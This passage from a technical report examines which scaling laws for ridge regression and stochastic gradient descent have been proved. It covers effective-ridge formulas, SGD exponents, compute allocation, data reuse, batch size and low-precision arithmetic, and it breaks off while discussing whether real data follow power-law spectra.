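Misiakiewicz and Saeed remove the condition and require only that the total signal is finite. For Gaussian inputs, a power-law spectrum and noiseless labels, their relative error is at most of order

$$\Bigl(1+\frac{n^{1-\alpha}\sqrt{\log n}}{\delta}\Bigr)^{6}\,\frac{(\log n)^{3.5}}{\sqrt n},$$

with probability at least $1-n^{-D}$. The same bound applies to every teacher. With noisy labels it is relative to the whole test error, including $\sigma^2$, which says little about a small excess error. But if one averages over the label noise, the signal and noise parts of the excess error each satisfy a relative bound of their own.

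For a constant ridge the first factor tends to 1, and the bound shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/2}$. This proves the rate

$$E \propto \left(\frac\delta n\right)^{\min(\beta-1,\,2\alpha)/\alpha},$$

which Favero's theorem left out.

The theorem establishes the exponent and the constant for large $n$ but does not guarantee accuracy at ordinary sample sizes. Even if every unspecified constant were 1, $(\log n)^{3.5}/\sqrt n$ would drop below 1 only at about two billion samples. The formula was accurate at far smaller sample sizes when Misiakiewicz and Saeed ran ridgeless regression on points from a sphere in 24 dimensions, with three different kernels. The average test error over 50 runs followed the formula down to two samples, and with 66 or more samples the standard deviation was below 15 per cent of the mean.

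A more general form of the theorem covers those inputs, which are not Gaussian. It splits the features into strong and weak ones. The strong features must satisfy a weaker version of the concentration condition, while the weak features may have heavy tails as long as together they act like an added ridge penalty.

### The proved formula is the replica formula

Misiakiewicz and Saeed prove the formula already given for noisy labels, with the same equation for $\kappa$. Only the symbols differ. They write $\lambda$ for the ridge, $\lambda_*$ for the effective ridge, and $\beta_{*,k}^2$ for the signal $\lambda_kw_k^2$. Setting $\sigma^2=0$ gives exactly the 2020 replica formula. Cheng and Montanari's formula is also the same, except that their ridge is $\delta/n$ because they average the squared errors.

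Cheng and Montanari also give the formula a simple interpretation. Imagine that the student observes each direction separately, once, as

$$\sqrt{\lambda_k}\,w_k+\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2+E}{n}}\;g_k,$$

where the $g_k$ are independent standard Gaussian numbers, and then applies ridge regression with ridge $\kappa$. If $E$ is this imaginary student's own average error, it equals the predicted error of the real student. The unlearned signal therefore acts as extra label noise of variance $E$, which is why the error appears on both sides of $E = B+\gamma(E+\sigma^2)$, with $B$ the squared bias and $\gamma = \frac1n\sum_k\lambda_k^2/(\lambda_k+\kappa)^2$.

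The proofs also justify a way to estimate the test error from the training data alone. According to the formula, the mean squared training error is $(\delta/(n\kappa))^2$ times the whole test error. The factor $\delta/(n\kappa)$ is close to $\frac{\delta}{n}\operatorname{Tr}(X^\top X+\delta I)^{-1}$, which can be computed from the inner products between training inputs. Dividing the training error by the square of this number gives an estimate called generalised cross-validation. Misiakiewicz and Saeed prove that the ratio of this estimate to the true test error is close to 1 for all ridges in a range at once. One can therefore choose a nearly optimal ridge without knowing the spectrum or the teacher.

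### Does the proof reach zero ridge?

The physics papers claim their exponents for a student that fits its data exactly, so the question is how small the ridge may be. Let $\delta = n^{1-\ell}$, so that the ridge stops affecting the exponent once $\ell$ exceeds $\alpha$. The conditions of Misiakiewicz and Saeed's theorem for Gaussian inputs allow $\ell$ up to just below $\alpha+1/16$. There is thus a narrow range in which the theorem applies and the ridge no longer matters, and the noiseless law

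$$E \propto n^{-\min(\beta-1,\,2\alpha)}$$

holds in that range.

For $\alpha$ below $3/2$, their more general theorem also covers $\delta=0$ if one treats all directions beyond the first $n^{1+\epsilon}$, for a small $\epsilon$, as an added ridge. For steeper spectra, these directions contain too little variance for the bound to shrink.

A short argument based on the published bounds removes the ridge for every $\alpha$. Let $\hat w_\delta$ be the student trained with a small ridge and $\hat w_0$ the one trained without. Both weight vectors are combinations of the training inputs, and $\hat w_0$ fits all the labels. If $r$ is the vector of errors that the ridge student makes on the training labels, the two students differ by the ridgeless fit to those errors:

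$$\hat w_0-\hat w_\delta = X(X^\top X)^{-1}r .$$

Misiakiewicz and Saeed prove that the mean square of the errors is close to $(\delta/n\kappa)^2E$, which is much smaller than $E$ when $\ell>\alpha$. Fitting these errors amplifies them on new inputs by at most a power of $\log n$. This follows from Cheng and Montanari's lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of $X^\top X$ and Misiakiewicz and Saeed's upper bound on the largest eigenvalue of $\Lambda^{1/2}(XX^\top+\delta I)^{-1}\Lambda^{1/2}$. The squared difference between the two students' predictions is therefore negligible compared with $E$, so the same law holds for the ridgeless student.

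The zero-ridge limit is therefore not a problem for a student limited by samples when the inputs are Gaussian and $d$ is infinite from the start. However, the argument shows only that the discrepancy goes to zero, at a rate far too slow to be useful in practice.

The law for a student limited by parameters is easier to prove. With unlimited samples, the student's error is the squared distance from the rescaled teacher to the span of $m$ Gaussian vectors. This distance is linear in the inverse, so the theorem on linear expressions is enough, and a similar comparison removes the ridge. The error then scales as $E\propto m^{-\min(\beta-1,\,\alpha)}$, with a logarithm at $\beta=\alpha+1$. This proves that the exponent for parameters is capped at $\alpha$, not $2\alpha$.

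### Finite samples and finite parameters

In the theorem of Defilippis and colleagues, the data and the features are both random. The features can be nonlinear functions of the input, and the random projection is a special case. The proof first treats the features as fixed and averages over the data, then averages over the features. The result holds with probability at least $1-n^{-D}-m^{-D}$, with the $n^{-1/2}+m^{-1/2}$ bound on relative error already quoted.

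Their formula looks complicated, but it simplifies. They divide the features by $\sqrt m$, so $\delta$ from here on is $1/m$ times the ridge for undivided features. In terms of the soft counts $K = \sum_k\lambda_k/(\lambda_k+\kappa)$ and $S = \sum_k\lambda_k^2/(\lambda_k+\kappa)^2$, their equation for the effective ridge becomes

$$\frac\delta n = \kappa\Bigl(1-\frac Kn\Bigr)\Bigl(1-\frac Km\Bigr).$$

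This is the equation from dynamical mean-field theory with $\delta/n$ in place of the imaginary frequency $i\omega$. The excess error is

$$E = \frac{1}{1-\Upsilon}\left[\sum_k\lambda_kw_k^2\,\frac{\kappa^2+\kappa\lambda_k\frac{K-S}{m-S}}{(\lambda_k+\kappa)^2}+\sigma^2\Upsilon\right], \qquad \Upsilon = \frac mn\left[\frac{K^2}{m^2}+\Bigl(1-\frac Km\Bigr)^2\frac{S}{m-S}\right].$$

As $m$ goes to infinity, $\Upsilon$ tends to $S/n=\gamma$ and the second term in the numerator vanishes, which leaves the replica formula. As $n$ goes to infinity, $K$ tends to $m$, and a fraction $\kappa/(\lambda_k+\kappa)$ of the signal in each direction remains as error. For an isotropic teacher with a power-law spectrum and noiseless labels, the formula reduces to the one used earlier to find the best ridge. The theorem therefore also confirms, for a positive ridge, the joint formula that Zhang derived with diagrams.

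### Exponents when everything scales together

Defilippis and colleagues then set $m = n^q$ and $\delta = n^{1-\ell}$ and calculate how their formula scales. The number of directions the student learns grows as $n^t$, where $t$ is the smallest of $\ell/\alpha$, $q$ and 1. These three values correspond to limits set by the ridge, the parameters and the samples. The noise part of the error decays with exponent $1-t$, and the signal part with exponent

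$$\min\Bigl\{\min(\beta-1,2\alpha)\,t,\;\; q+\bigl(\min(\beta-1,\alpha)-1\bigr)t\Bigr\}.$$

For $\beta$ below $\alpha+1$, the first expression is never larger than the second, so the signal part is $n^{-(\beta-1)t}$. It depends only on how many directions are learned, regardless of what limits that number.

Easier tasks are more complicated because the second expression, which comes from the random projection, can be smaller. For example, when $\alpha=2$, $\beta=4$, the labels are noiseless and the ridge is negligible, the exponent is 3 with unlimited parameters but only 2.2 with $m=n^{1.2}$, although the student still has far more parameters than samples. According to the formula, the exponent reaches 3 only when $m$ grows at least as fast as $n^2$.

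The same expressions give a general formula for the smallest model that attains the minimax rate with noisy labels. It has $n^{q_*}$ parameters, where

$$q_* = 1-\frac{\min(\beta-1,\alpha)}{1+\min(\beta-1,2\alpha)} .$$

This exponent is smallest at $\beta=\alpha+1$. For $\alpha=2$, it is $1/3$ when $\beta=3$ but 0.6 when $\beta=5$.

### Where the joint exponents are proved

The formula's exponents describe the true error only where the bound on the discrepancy between the formula and the true error goes to zero. According to Defilippis and colleagues, this happens for $\ell$ up to $\alpha+1/12$ when $m$ is at least $n$, and for $\ell$ up to at least $q(\alpha+1/16)$ when $m$ is smaller. The proved range again extends slightly past the point where the ridge stops mattering, which is $\ell=\alpha$ in the first case and $\ell=q\alpha$ in the second. The range also includes the best ridge for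 noisy labels. The theorem does not cover a ridge of exactly zero, though Defilippis and colleagues expect a longer proof to cover a wider range.

One of their assumptions restricts the result further. It requires the ratio

$$\frac{\sum_k\lambda_kw_k^2/(\lambda_k+\kappa)}{\kappa\sum_k\lambda_kw_k^2/(\lambda_k+\kappa)^2}$$

to stay below a constant. Defilippis and colleagues state that power laws satisfy this, but they do so only for $\beta$ below $\alpha+1$. Above that value the teacher's squared weights have a finite sum. As $\kappa$ shrinks, the numerator tends to this sum while the denominator goes to zero, so the ratio grows without limit. The joint exponents for easier tasks, including the example with $m=n^{1.2}$, therefore follow from the formula but not from the theorem as stated. Defilippis and colleagues call the assumption technical and believe that more work would remove it.

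The case $m=n$ needs separate treatment. The equation for the effective ridge then gives $1-K/n = \sqrt{\delta/(n\kappa)}$, which shrinks as $n^{-(\ell-\alpha)/2}$ when $\ell$ exceeds $\alpha$. The factor $1/(1-\Upsilon)$ grows at the inverse rate, so the noiseless error is

$$E \propto n^{-(\beta-1)+(\ell-\alpha)/2}$$

for $\beta$ below $\alpha+1$. The rate theorem misses this correction at $q=1$, although the same paper notes that the error diverges there as the ridge goes to zero. With noisy labels, the noise part grows as $n^{(\ell-\alpha)/2}$ instead of levelling off. Within the proved range the correction is at most a factor of about $n^{1/24}$, or 1.8 at a million samples, but a faster-shrinking ridge would make it larger.

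The correction disappears if $m/n$ stays fixed at a value other than 1. For $m$ below $n$, no ridge is necessary, because the least-squares identity $E = E_m\bigl(1+m/(n-m-1)\bigr)$ is exact on average over Gaussian training data, and the law for $E_m$, the error with unlimited samples, is proved. If the ratio of parameters to samples is fixed below 1, the error of a ridgeless student therefore scales as $n^{-\min(\beta-1,\,\alpha)}$ for every teacher. Swapping samples and parameters extends the result to ratios above 1, but only for isotropic teachers. For other teachers with more parameters than samples, the published theorem still requires a small ridge.

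## What is proved for SGD when model and data are both finite?

The ridge theorems describe a student that minimises its training objective exactly, but large models usually learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), often in a single pass over the data. In 2024, Lin and colleagues proved a law for single-pass SGD that holds for any finite number of parameters and samples. It confirms the heuristic exponents for model size and training time. Its exponent for data is smaller than that of a student that fits noiseless labels exactly, because a single pass extracts less from each sample.

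### A joint law for one-pass SGD

Each step of one-pass SGD follows the gradient of the squared error on one new sample, so the number of steps equals the number of samples $n$. The theorem assumes:

- Gaussian inputs with $\lambda_k = k^{-\alpha}$ and $\alpha>1$;
- a random projection with independent Gaussian entries of variance $1/m$;
- a random isotropic teacher;
- label noise with a variance of order one;
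- a step size that starts at $\gamma$, below a constant that depends on $\alpha$, and halves after every $n/\log_2 n$ steps.

With probability at least $1-e^{-cm}$ over the projection, for some constant $c>0$, the excess error averaged over teachers and samples satisfies

$$E \asymp m^{-(\alpha-1)}+(\gamma n_{\rm eff})^{-(\alpha-1)/\alpha}, \qquad n_{\rm eff}=\frac{n}{\log_2 n}.$$

The symbol $\asymp$ means that the two sides agree up to constant factors, which here depend only on $\alpha$. The relation holds without taking any quantity to infinity.

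The logarithm comes from the step-size schedule. The first $n_{\rm eff}$ steps have size $\gamma$, and all the later steps together add at most about the same amount of movement. Lin and colleagues prove the same law with $n$ in place of $n_{\rm eff}$ for SGD with a constant step size and weights averaged over the whole run.

### How the proof splits the error

The proof divides the excess error into an approximation error, a bias and a variance. The approximation error, $E_m$, is the error of the best student in the random subspace. On average, no $m$-dimensional subspace captures more of an isotropic teacher's signal than the first $m$ directions do, so $E_m$ averages at least $\sum_{k>m}\lambda_k$, which is of order $m^{-(\alpha-1)}$.

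For the upper bound, the student is fitted to only the first $m/2$ directions. Its features are mixtures, so it also picks up some of the later directions. This adds an error of at most about $m^{-\alpha}$ per unit of squared teacher weight. With $m/2$ weights of average size 1, the total is again of order $m^{-(\alpha-1)}$.

The other two parts depend on the covariance matrix of the $m$ features. A lemma on this sketched spectrum states that, with high probability, all $m$ eigenvalues are within constant factors of $1, 2^{-\alpha}, \dots, m^{-\alpha}$. The smallest eigenvalues are the hardest to control, because the random mixing could have made them much smaller. The directions beyond the $m$-th prevent this by together adding about $m^{-\alpha}$ to every eigenvalue.

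The bias is the error of the average SGD student relative to the best one in the subspace. Averaged over the samples, SGD follows gradient descent with unlimited data. For a feature direction with eigenvalue $\tilde\lambda$, the remaining error per unit of squared weight is at most about

$$\tilde\lambda\,(1-\gamma\tilde\lambda)^{2n_{\rm eff}},$$

and this never exceeds a multiple of $1/(\gamma n_{\rm eff})$. Let $K=(\gamma n_{\rm eff})^{1/\alpha}$ be the number of directions the student has had time to learn. These $K$ directions contribute at most about $K/(\gamma n_{\rm eff}) = K^{-(\alpha-1)}$, and the signal in the later directions has the same order. If $m$ is smaller than $K$, the approximation error takes over.

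The variance comes from the noise in the individual gradients. It is of order

$$\frac{\min(m,K)}{n_{\rm eff}},$$

the number of learned directions divided by the effective number of samples.

### Why the variance drops out

The theorem offers a reason why the formulas fitted to language models have no variance term. In this model the variance grows with $m$ only until $m$ reaches $K$. After that, extra parameters add directions that the student has no time to learn, so it can't fit noise in them either. For $m$ above $K$ the variance is

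$$\frac{K}{n_{\rm eff}} = \gamma K^{-(\alpha-1)},$$

which is $\gamma$ times the order of the bias. Since $\gamma$ is at most a constant, the variance never dominates.

For an isotropic teacher, with a constant $\gamma$ and a large model, the variance falls at the same rate as the bias. Lin and colleagues' description of the variance as strictly higher order than the other terms is therefore too strong in this case. The variance disappears from the law only because the law ignores constant factors. The variance becomes negligible if $n$ is far above $m^\alpha$, or if the initial step size is small.

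They conjecture that language models show no variance term for a similar reason, since these models are trained on their data only once or a few times. As evidence, they cite experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues, in which training for up to seven passes required a more complicated formula.

### Teachers that are not isotropic

For a general teacher with $1<\beta<\alpha+1$, the law becomes

$$E \asymp m^{-(\beta-1)}+(\gamma n_{\rm eff})^{-(\beta-1)/\alpha}+\frac{\min\bigl(m,(\gamma n_{\rm eff})^{1/\alpha}\bigr)}{n_{\rm eff}} .$$

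For $\beta\le\alpha$, the last term is never larger than the others. For easier tasks it can dominate, because with a constant $\gamma$ the student learns more directions than the noise makes worthwhile. A smaller initial step size corrects this. If the model is large enough, the best choice is $\gamma\propto n_{\rm eff}^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, and then

$$E \asymp m^{-(\beta-1)}+n_{\rm eff}^{-(\beta-1)/\beta}.$$

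The data exponent is now the minimax one for noisy labels. The smaller step size does the work of a tuned ridge.

The restriction to $\beta<\alpha+1$ comes from the error that mixing adds. When $\beta$ is below this limit, the squared weights of the first $m/2$ directions add up to about $m^{1+\alpha-\beta}$, which gives an approximation error of $m^{-(\beta-1)}$. Above the limit they add up to a constant, and the bound is $m^{-\alpha}$, the cap already derived for students limited by their parameters. An appendix lemma by Lin and colleagues omits the restriction, as does the approximation part of a later theorem by Lin, Wu and Bartlett. Neither can be right for $\beta>\alpha+1$, because the error cannot fall faster than $m^{-\alpha}$. For $\beta\ge\alpha+1$, Lin and colleagues give upper and lower bounds on the total error that don't match.

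They also treat a spectrum at the edge of the allowed range, $\lambda_k\propto k^{-1}(\log k)^{-p}$ with $p>1$. For an isotropic teacher the law is then

$$E \asymp (\log m)^{-(p-1)}+\bigl(\log(\gamma n_{\rm eff})\bigr)^{-(p-1)} .$$

With $p=2$, halving the first term requires squaring the number of parameters. Finite total variance therefore does not guarantee that the error follows a power law.

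### Which heuristic claims the theorem tests

In simulations with $\sigma=1$ and $\gamma=0.1$, Lin and colleagues fitted the test error with a constant plus a power law in $m$ and a power law in $n_{\rm eff}$. They averaged over 1,000 draws of the teacher and the projection.

| $\alpha$ | Directions $d$ | Model exponent, fitted | Model exponent, theory | Data exponent, fitted | Data exponent, theory |
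|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 20,000 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 1.07 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

The agreement is good, even though the theorem doesn't guarantee a clean power law over a limited range. The data exponents are for $n_{\rm eff}$, and the slopes against $n$ would be about a tenth smaller near 10,000 samples.

For $\beta$ below $\alpha+1$, the theorem confirms the model law, $m^{-(\beta-1)}$, and the time law, $t^{-(\beta-1)/\alpha}$, two of the three laws that Bordelon and colleagues derived with dynamical mean-field theory. It confirms the time law because $n$ small steps of size $\gamma$ correspond to a training time of about $\gamma n$.

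The theorem doesn't test the law for samples, $n^{-(\beta-1)}$, because in one-pass SGD the number of samples equals the number of steps, and the number of steps limits learning first. For $\alpha=2$, a ridgeless student could learn about 6,400 directions from 10,000 samples, but 10,000 steps are enough to learn only about 100. Lin and colleagues note that their result agrees with the formula of Bordelon and colleagues when the number of steps equals the number of samples.

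The resulting data exponents differ a lot. For $\alpha=2$ they are:

| $\beta$ | Exact fit, noiseless labels | One-pass SGD, constant $\gamma$, noisy labels | One-pass SGD, tuned $\gamma$, noisy labels | Minimax, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Label noise does not cause the small exponents in the first two rows. The upper bound of Lin and colleagues multiplies the variance term by the noise variance plus a multiple of the total signal, so that term stays positive without noise. The lower bound on the bias also holds without noise. For $\beta\le\alpha$ the two bounds still match, so one-pass SGD has the exponent $(\beta-1)/\alpha$ even with perfect labels.

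Bounds up to constant factors also don't determine the shape of the joint law. The sum of two positive terms is between one and two times the larger term, so the theorem would still hold with a maximum in place of the sum. The formula of Kaplan and colleagues, which adds two terms and then raises the result to a power, is also within a constant factor of the sum. The theorem therefore can't be used to choose between that formula and the one of Hoffmann and colleagues.

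The gap between the upper and lower bounds also makes slopes over a limited range of $n$ uncertain. If the upper bound were ten times the lower one, a slope measured over a thousandfold increase in $n$ could differ from the true exponent by as much as $1/3$. The ridge theorems are sharper because the relative error of their formula goes to zero.

### Dividing a computing budget

One step of SGD takes compute proportional to $m$, so a full pass takes $C=mn$. For $\beta\le\alpha$, balancing the model and data terms gives the compute rule of Bordelon and colleagues, $m\propto C^{1/(\alpha+1)}$, up to logarithms and with samples in place of training time. The rule now has a proof that covers SGD noise, but it establishes only the exponents.

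For $\beta$ between $\alpha$ and $\alpha+1$ with noisy labels, the best step size shrinks as the budget grows, which changes the allocation:

$$m\propto C^{1/(\beta+1)}, \qquad n\propto C^{\beta/(\beta+1)}, \qquad E\propto C^{-(\beta-1)/(\beta+1)} .$$

For $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=2.5$, a budget a thousand times larger should go into about 7 times as many parameters and 140 times as many samples. The rule for harder tasks would give factors of 10 and 100.

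### Easy tasks with noiseless labels

In *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws*, Paquette, Xiao and colleagues (2024) extend the compute rule to very easy tasks, for one-pass SGD with noiseless labels and a constant step size. In this report's notation, their $\alpha$ is $\alpha/2$ and their $\beta$ is $(\beta-\alpha)/2$.

Their starting point is an exact equation for the average error after $t$ steps, given the projection:

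$$E(t) = E_{\rm GD}(t)+\sum_{s=0}^{t-1}h(t-1-s)\,E(s) .$$

$E_{\rm GD}$ is essentially the error of gradient descent with unlimited data. The sum adds the noise from using single samples. With noiseless labels, the gradient noise at step $s$ is proportional to the error at that step, and $h$ describes how much of that noise remains after later steps. The error therefore depends on a weighted sum of its own past values, which makes this a Volterra equation.

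For $\alpha>1$, Paquette and colleagues find that the error is of the order of

$$t^{-(\beta-1)/\alpha}+m^{-\min(\beta-1,\,\alpha)}+\frac{t^{-(1-1/\alpha)}}{m}+t^{-(2-1/\alpha)} .$$

The first two terms are the time and model laws, with the model exponent capped at $\alpha$. The third appears only for $\beta>\alpha+1$. It arises because the random projection spreads a small part of the leading directions over many small-eigenvalue feature directions, which SGD learns slowly. The mean-field equations contain the same extra term. The fourth term is SGD noise.

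Which terms matter depends on the task, and so does the best use of a budget $C=mt$:

| Task | Terms that balance | Best $m$ | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta<\alpha+1$ | time and model | $C^{1/(\alpha+1)}$ | $C^{-(\beta-1)/(\alpha+1)}$ |
| $\alpha+1<\beta<2\alpha$ | time and slow features | $C^{(\beta-\alpha)/\beta}$ | $C^{-(\beta-1)/\beta}$ |
| $\beta>2\alpha$ | SGD noise and slow features | $C^{1/2}$ | $C^{-(1-1/(2\alpha))}$ |

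For $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=3.5$, balancing only the time and model terms would give $m\propto C^{0.38}$ and an error scaling as $C^{-0.77}$. The full formula gives $m\propto C^{0.43}$ and an error scaling as $C^{-0.71}$. The best model is larger than under the two-term balance because it is better to stop training before the slow features are learned and use the computation for more parameters.

In the last row, parameters and steps should grow equally fast whatever the exponents, as Hoffmann and colleagues found for language models. Paquette and colleagues suggest that this may reflect a universal law. Parameters and steps should also grow equally fast in two of the four phases with $\alpha<1$. In all four, the total variance grows without limit as $d$ increases, so $d$ has to stay proportional to $m$.

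SGD noise sets the exponent for $\beta>2\alpha$, so another optimiser might improve it. *Scaling Laws of SignSGD in Linear Regression* (2026), which starts from the model of Paquette and colleagues, describes 2025 work arguing that a dimension-adapted form of Nesterov acceleration gives a better law for $\alpha>1$.

### What Paquette and colleagues prove

The equation for $E(t)$ still contains the random projection. To remove it, Paquette and colleagues replace the inverse of a random matrix with a deterministic equivalent. Their fixed-point equation is the mean-field equation for unlimited samples, $-z=\kappa(1-K/m)$, where $K$ is again the soft count of learned directions and $-z$ corresponds to the ridge.

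They prove that the solution of the resulting deterministic equation follows the four-term formula up to constant factors. The proof covers $1<\beta<3\alpha+2$, apart from the boundaries between phases, for step sizes up to half the stability limit. They don't prove that the deterministic equation describes SGD on a random projection, but they point to good numerical evidence that it does. They expect a proof to need its own analysis, because the deterministic replacement has to be unusually precise.

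The theorem of Lin and colleagues closes this gap for $\beta\le\alpha$, but for SGD with a decreasing step size or averaged weights. For $\alpha<\beta<\alpha+1$ and noiseless labels, it shows only that the error is at least the sum of the time and model terms. The new exponents for easier tasks depend on the unproved replacement.

In numerical experiments on models with 200 to 12,800 parameters, the deterministic equation reproduced the training curves of SGD. On the boundary $\beta=2\alpha$, with $\alpha=1.4$, the lowest error for each compute budget fell with a fitted exponent of 0.648, close to the predicted 0.643. Two ways of fitting the best model size gave exponents of 0.508 and 0.525, compared with a predicted 0.5.

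Convergence to the predicted exponents can be very slow, especially near a boundary between phases. The measured exponents were still changing at the largest sizes Paquette and colleagues could reach in a day on one A100 GPU. They warn that exponents fitted to real models may not have converged either.

These laws also stop holding when the labels are noisy. Each step then adds noise that does not shrink with the error, so the error of SGD with a constant step size levels off at order $\gamma\sigma^2$. Lin and colleagues avoid this floor by decreasing the step size or averaging the weights.

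### Reusing the data

For $\beta<\alpha$, one-pass SGD falls short of the minimax rate because it takes too few steps. Lin, Wu and Bartlett prove that further passes over the same samples make up the difference. At each of $L$ steps, their algorithm picks one of the $n$ samples at random. With noise of order one and $\beta\le\alpha$, the average excess error is

$$E \asymp m^{-(\beta-1)}+(\gamma L_{\rm eff})^{-(\beta-1)/\alpha}, \qquad L_{\rm eff}=\frac{L}{\log_2L},$$

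as long as $\gamma L_{\rm eff}$ is at most of order $n^{\alpha/\beta}$. The step size has to be slightly smaller than before, at most of order $1/\log n$.

Reusing a sample helps as much as adding a new one for up to about $n^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ passes. This reuse raises the data exponent from $(\beta-1)/\alpha$ to $(\beta-1)/\beta$. For $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1.5$, the exponent rises from 0.25 to 0.33, so halving the error takes 8 times as many samples instead of 16. The number of useful passes is then about 10 for a thousand samples and 100 for a million, ignoring constants and logarithms. In simulations with these values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and 1,000 parameters, the fitted slopes were close to both predictions.

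Data reuse does not improve the exponent for an isotropic teacher or an easier one, because one-pass SGD with a tuned step size already reaches the minimax rate in these cases.

Reusing samples doesn't change the best way to divide a computing budget $C$ between steps and parameters, but it lowers the number of distinct samples required from $C^{\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$ to $C^{\beta/(\alpha+1)}$. In the example with $\beta=1.5$, a budget of $10^9$ requires about 30,000 distinct samples instead of a million.

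The proof has one more error term than the one-pass proof because SGD on a fixed dataset fluctuates around full gradient descent on that dataset. Lin, Wu and Bartlett bound the size of this fluctuation. It goes to zero with the step size, and for $\beta\le\alpha$ it is at most of the same order as the other terms.

Their bounds also come close to the heuristic law for samples. They control the noise-free part of the gradient-descent error up to a training time of about $n^\alpha$. If $m$ is at least a constant multiple of $n$ and $\beta<\alpha+1$, this part has fallen to $n^{-(\beta-1)}$ by that time. In the heuristic calculations, the error changes from being limited by training time to being limited by sample size at this same level.

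The number of useful passes depends on the model of the data. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) analyses a solvable model whose spectrum includes a power $b$ of the logarithm. In this model, $k$ passes over $n$ samples match $kn$ new samples while $k$ is well below $(\log n)^b$, after which further passes no longer change the order of the error. Larger datasets therefore allow more useful passes in both models, but the limit grows only as a power of $\log n$ in this model, compared with a power of $n$ in the other.

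### Mini-batches

In practice, each step usually averages the gradient over a batch of samples. Chen, Zhou and Zhou (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Dynamic Mini-Batch SGD in Sketched Linear Regression*, allow the batch size to change during training. Their step size rises during a warm-up, stays constant for a while and then decays. For one pass with $T$ steps, noise of order one and $\beta<\alpha+1$, they prove that

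$$E \asymp m^{-(\beta-1)}+(\gamma T)^{-(\beta-1)/\alpha}+\frac{\log T}{T\,B_{\rm eff}}\,\min\Bigl(m,\Bigl(\frac{\gamma T}{\log T}\Bigr)^{1/\alpha}\Bigr) .$$

$B_{\rm eff}$ is an average batch size that gives more weight to the steps whose noise remains at the end of training. If the number of steps is fixed, the batch size does not affect the first two terms. Their schedule also removes the logarithm from the second term.

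With a fixed dataset, however, larger batches mean fewer steps. A constant batch size $B$ gives $n/B$ steps, so the second term grows by a factor of $B^{(\beta-1)/\alpha}$. With $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1.5$, a batch size of 16 doubles this term. The data exponent stays at $(\beta-1)/\alpha$ while $B$ is constant, but drops to $(1-q)(\beta-1)/\alpha$ on hard tasks if $B$ grows as $n^q$.

On tasks with $\beta$ between $\alpha$ and $\alpha+1$, large batches can replace the small step size. According to the formula, a batch size of about $n^{1-\alpha/\beta}$ with a constant step size $\gamma$ gives the minimax exponent, up to logarithmic factors.

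Chen and colleagues also derive the best way to distribute a fixed number of samples over a fixed number of steps. Each step's batch size should be proportional to the square root of the influence that its noise has on the final error. In simulations with 64 parameters and 512 samples, this lowered the variance to 0.68 times its value with equal batches, close to the predicted 0.69. Using small batches early and large ones late raised the variance to 1.5 times its value with equal batches. The improvement is a constant factor and doesn't change the exponent.

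A second theorem covers SGD that reuses samples, where the batch size affects only the fluctuation around gradient descent. The theorem requires $\gamma L\log n$ to stay below a small multiple of $n$, so it does not cover the longer runs in which reusing data improves the exponent.

### Low-precision arithmetic

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, ask what happens if the computer rounds the data, features, parameters and gradients during one-pass SGD. They assume an isotropic teacher and random rounding that is correct on average. Their upper bound on the excess error has the form

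$$m_{\rm eff}^{-(\alpha-1)}+n_{\rm eff}^{-(\alpha-1)/\alpha}+\epsilon ,$$

up to a constant factor. Here $n_{\rm eff}$ is the number of samples after a reduction for rounding errors, and $\epsilon$ measures how much rounding distorts the features. The exponents are the same as at full precision, but the error can no longer fall to zero.

Floating-point numbers have rounding errors proportional to their size. In that case $m_{\rm eff}=m$, and for $\alpha=2$ the effective number of samples is

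$$n_{\rm eff} = n\,\frac{1-\epsilon}{(1+\epsilon')^2},$$

where $\epsilon'$ measures the rounding of parameters, activations and gradients. If both error measures are 0.1, rounding costs about a quarter of the data.

Integer formats have rounding errors of a fixed size, which matter most for the weakest features. If $q$ is the combined variance of these errors, then

$$\epsilon = \frac{q}{m^{-\alpha}+q} .$$

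Once $m$ passes about $q^{-1/\alpha}$, the rounding errors exceed the smallest feature eigenvalue, and extra parameters contribute little. Zhang and colleagues connect this with earlier experiments on language models. In those experiments, integer formats reduced the effective model size, while floating-point formats mainly added a separate loss term that depends on precision, model size and the amount of data.

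The theory is less complete than the full-precision one. The main theorems assume that the covariance matrix of the rounded features commutes with that of the exact features. Without this assumption, the upper bound includes a penalty that depends on the ratio of the largest to the smallest feature eigenvalue, a ratio of order $m^\alpha$. The floor in the lower bounds is of order $\epsilon^2$, compared with $\epsilon$ in the upper bounds, so for $\epsilon=10^{-3}$ the true floor could be anywhere between about $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-3}$. The lower bounds also don't show any loss of effective model size for integer formats.

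In simulations, Zhang and colleagues fitted a model exponent of 0.50 and a data exponent of 0.34 for $\alpha=1.5$, and exponents of 1.01 and 0.50 for $\alpha=2$. All four are close to the full-precision theory. These runs don't test the predicted reduction in effective model size, $m_{\rm eff}$. If every rounding error has the stated variance of $10^{-8}$, the predicted reduction is less than 0.01 per cent in the runs that vary the number of parameters.

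## Which assumptions carry the result, and do real data meet them?

The theorems assume certain properties of the data and the features, and the exponents change or disappear when these assumptions fail. Measurements on images support several of them, at least roughly. For neural networks, the assumption that fails most clearly is that the features stay fixed during training.

### A power law over a long range

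The error at $n$ samples depends mostly on the signal beyond about the $n$-th direction. A decay measured over the first thousand directions therefore supports predictions up to about a thousand samples, and predictions for larger samples assume that the same decay continues.

This limitation is serious when exponents are small, because a slow power law and a logarithm look nearly the same over a factor of ten in size. For the logarithmic spectrum that Lin and colleagues treat, with $p=2$, the parameter-limited error falls roughly as $1/\log m$. That is the same decline as a power law with exponent 0.12 between 1,000 and 10,000 parameters, and with exponent 0.07 between one and ten million. Exponents measured on images can be this small.

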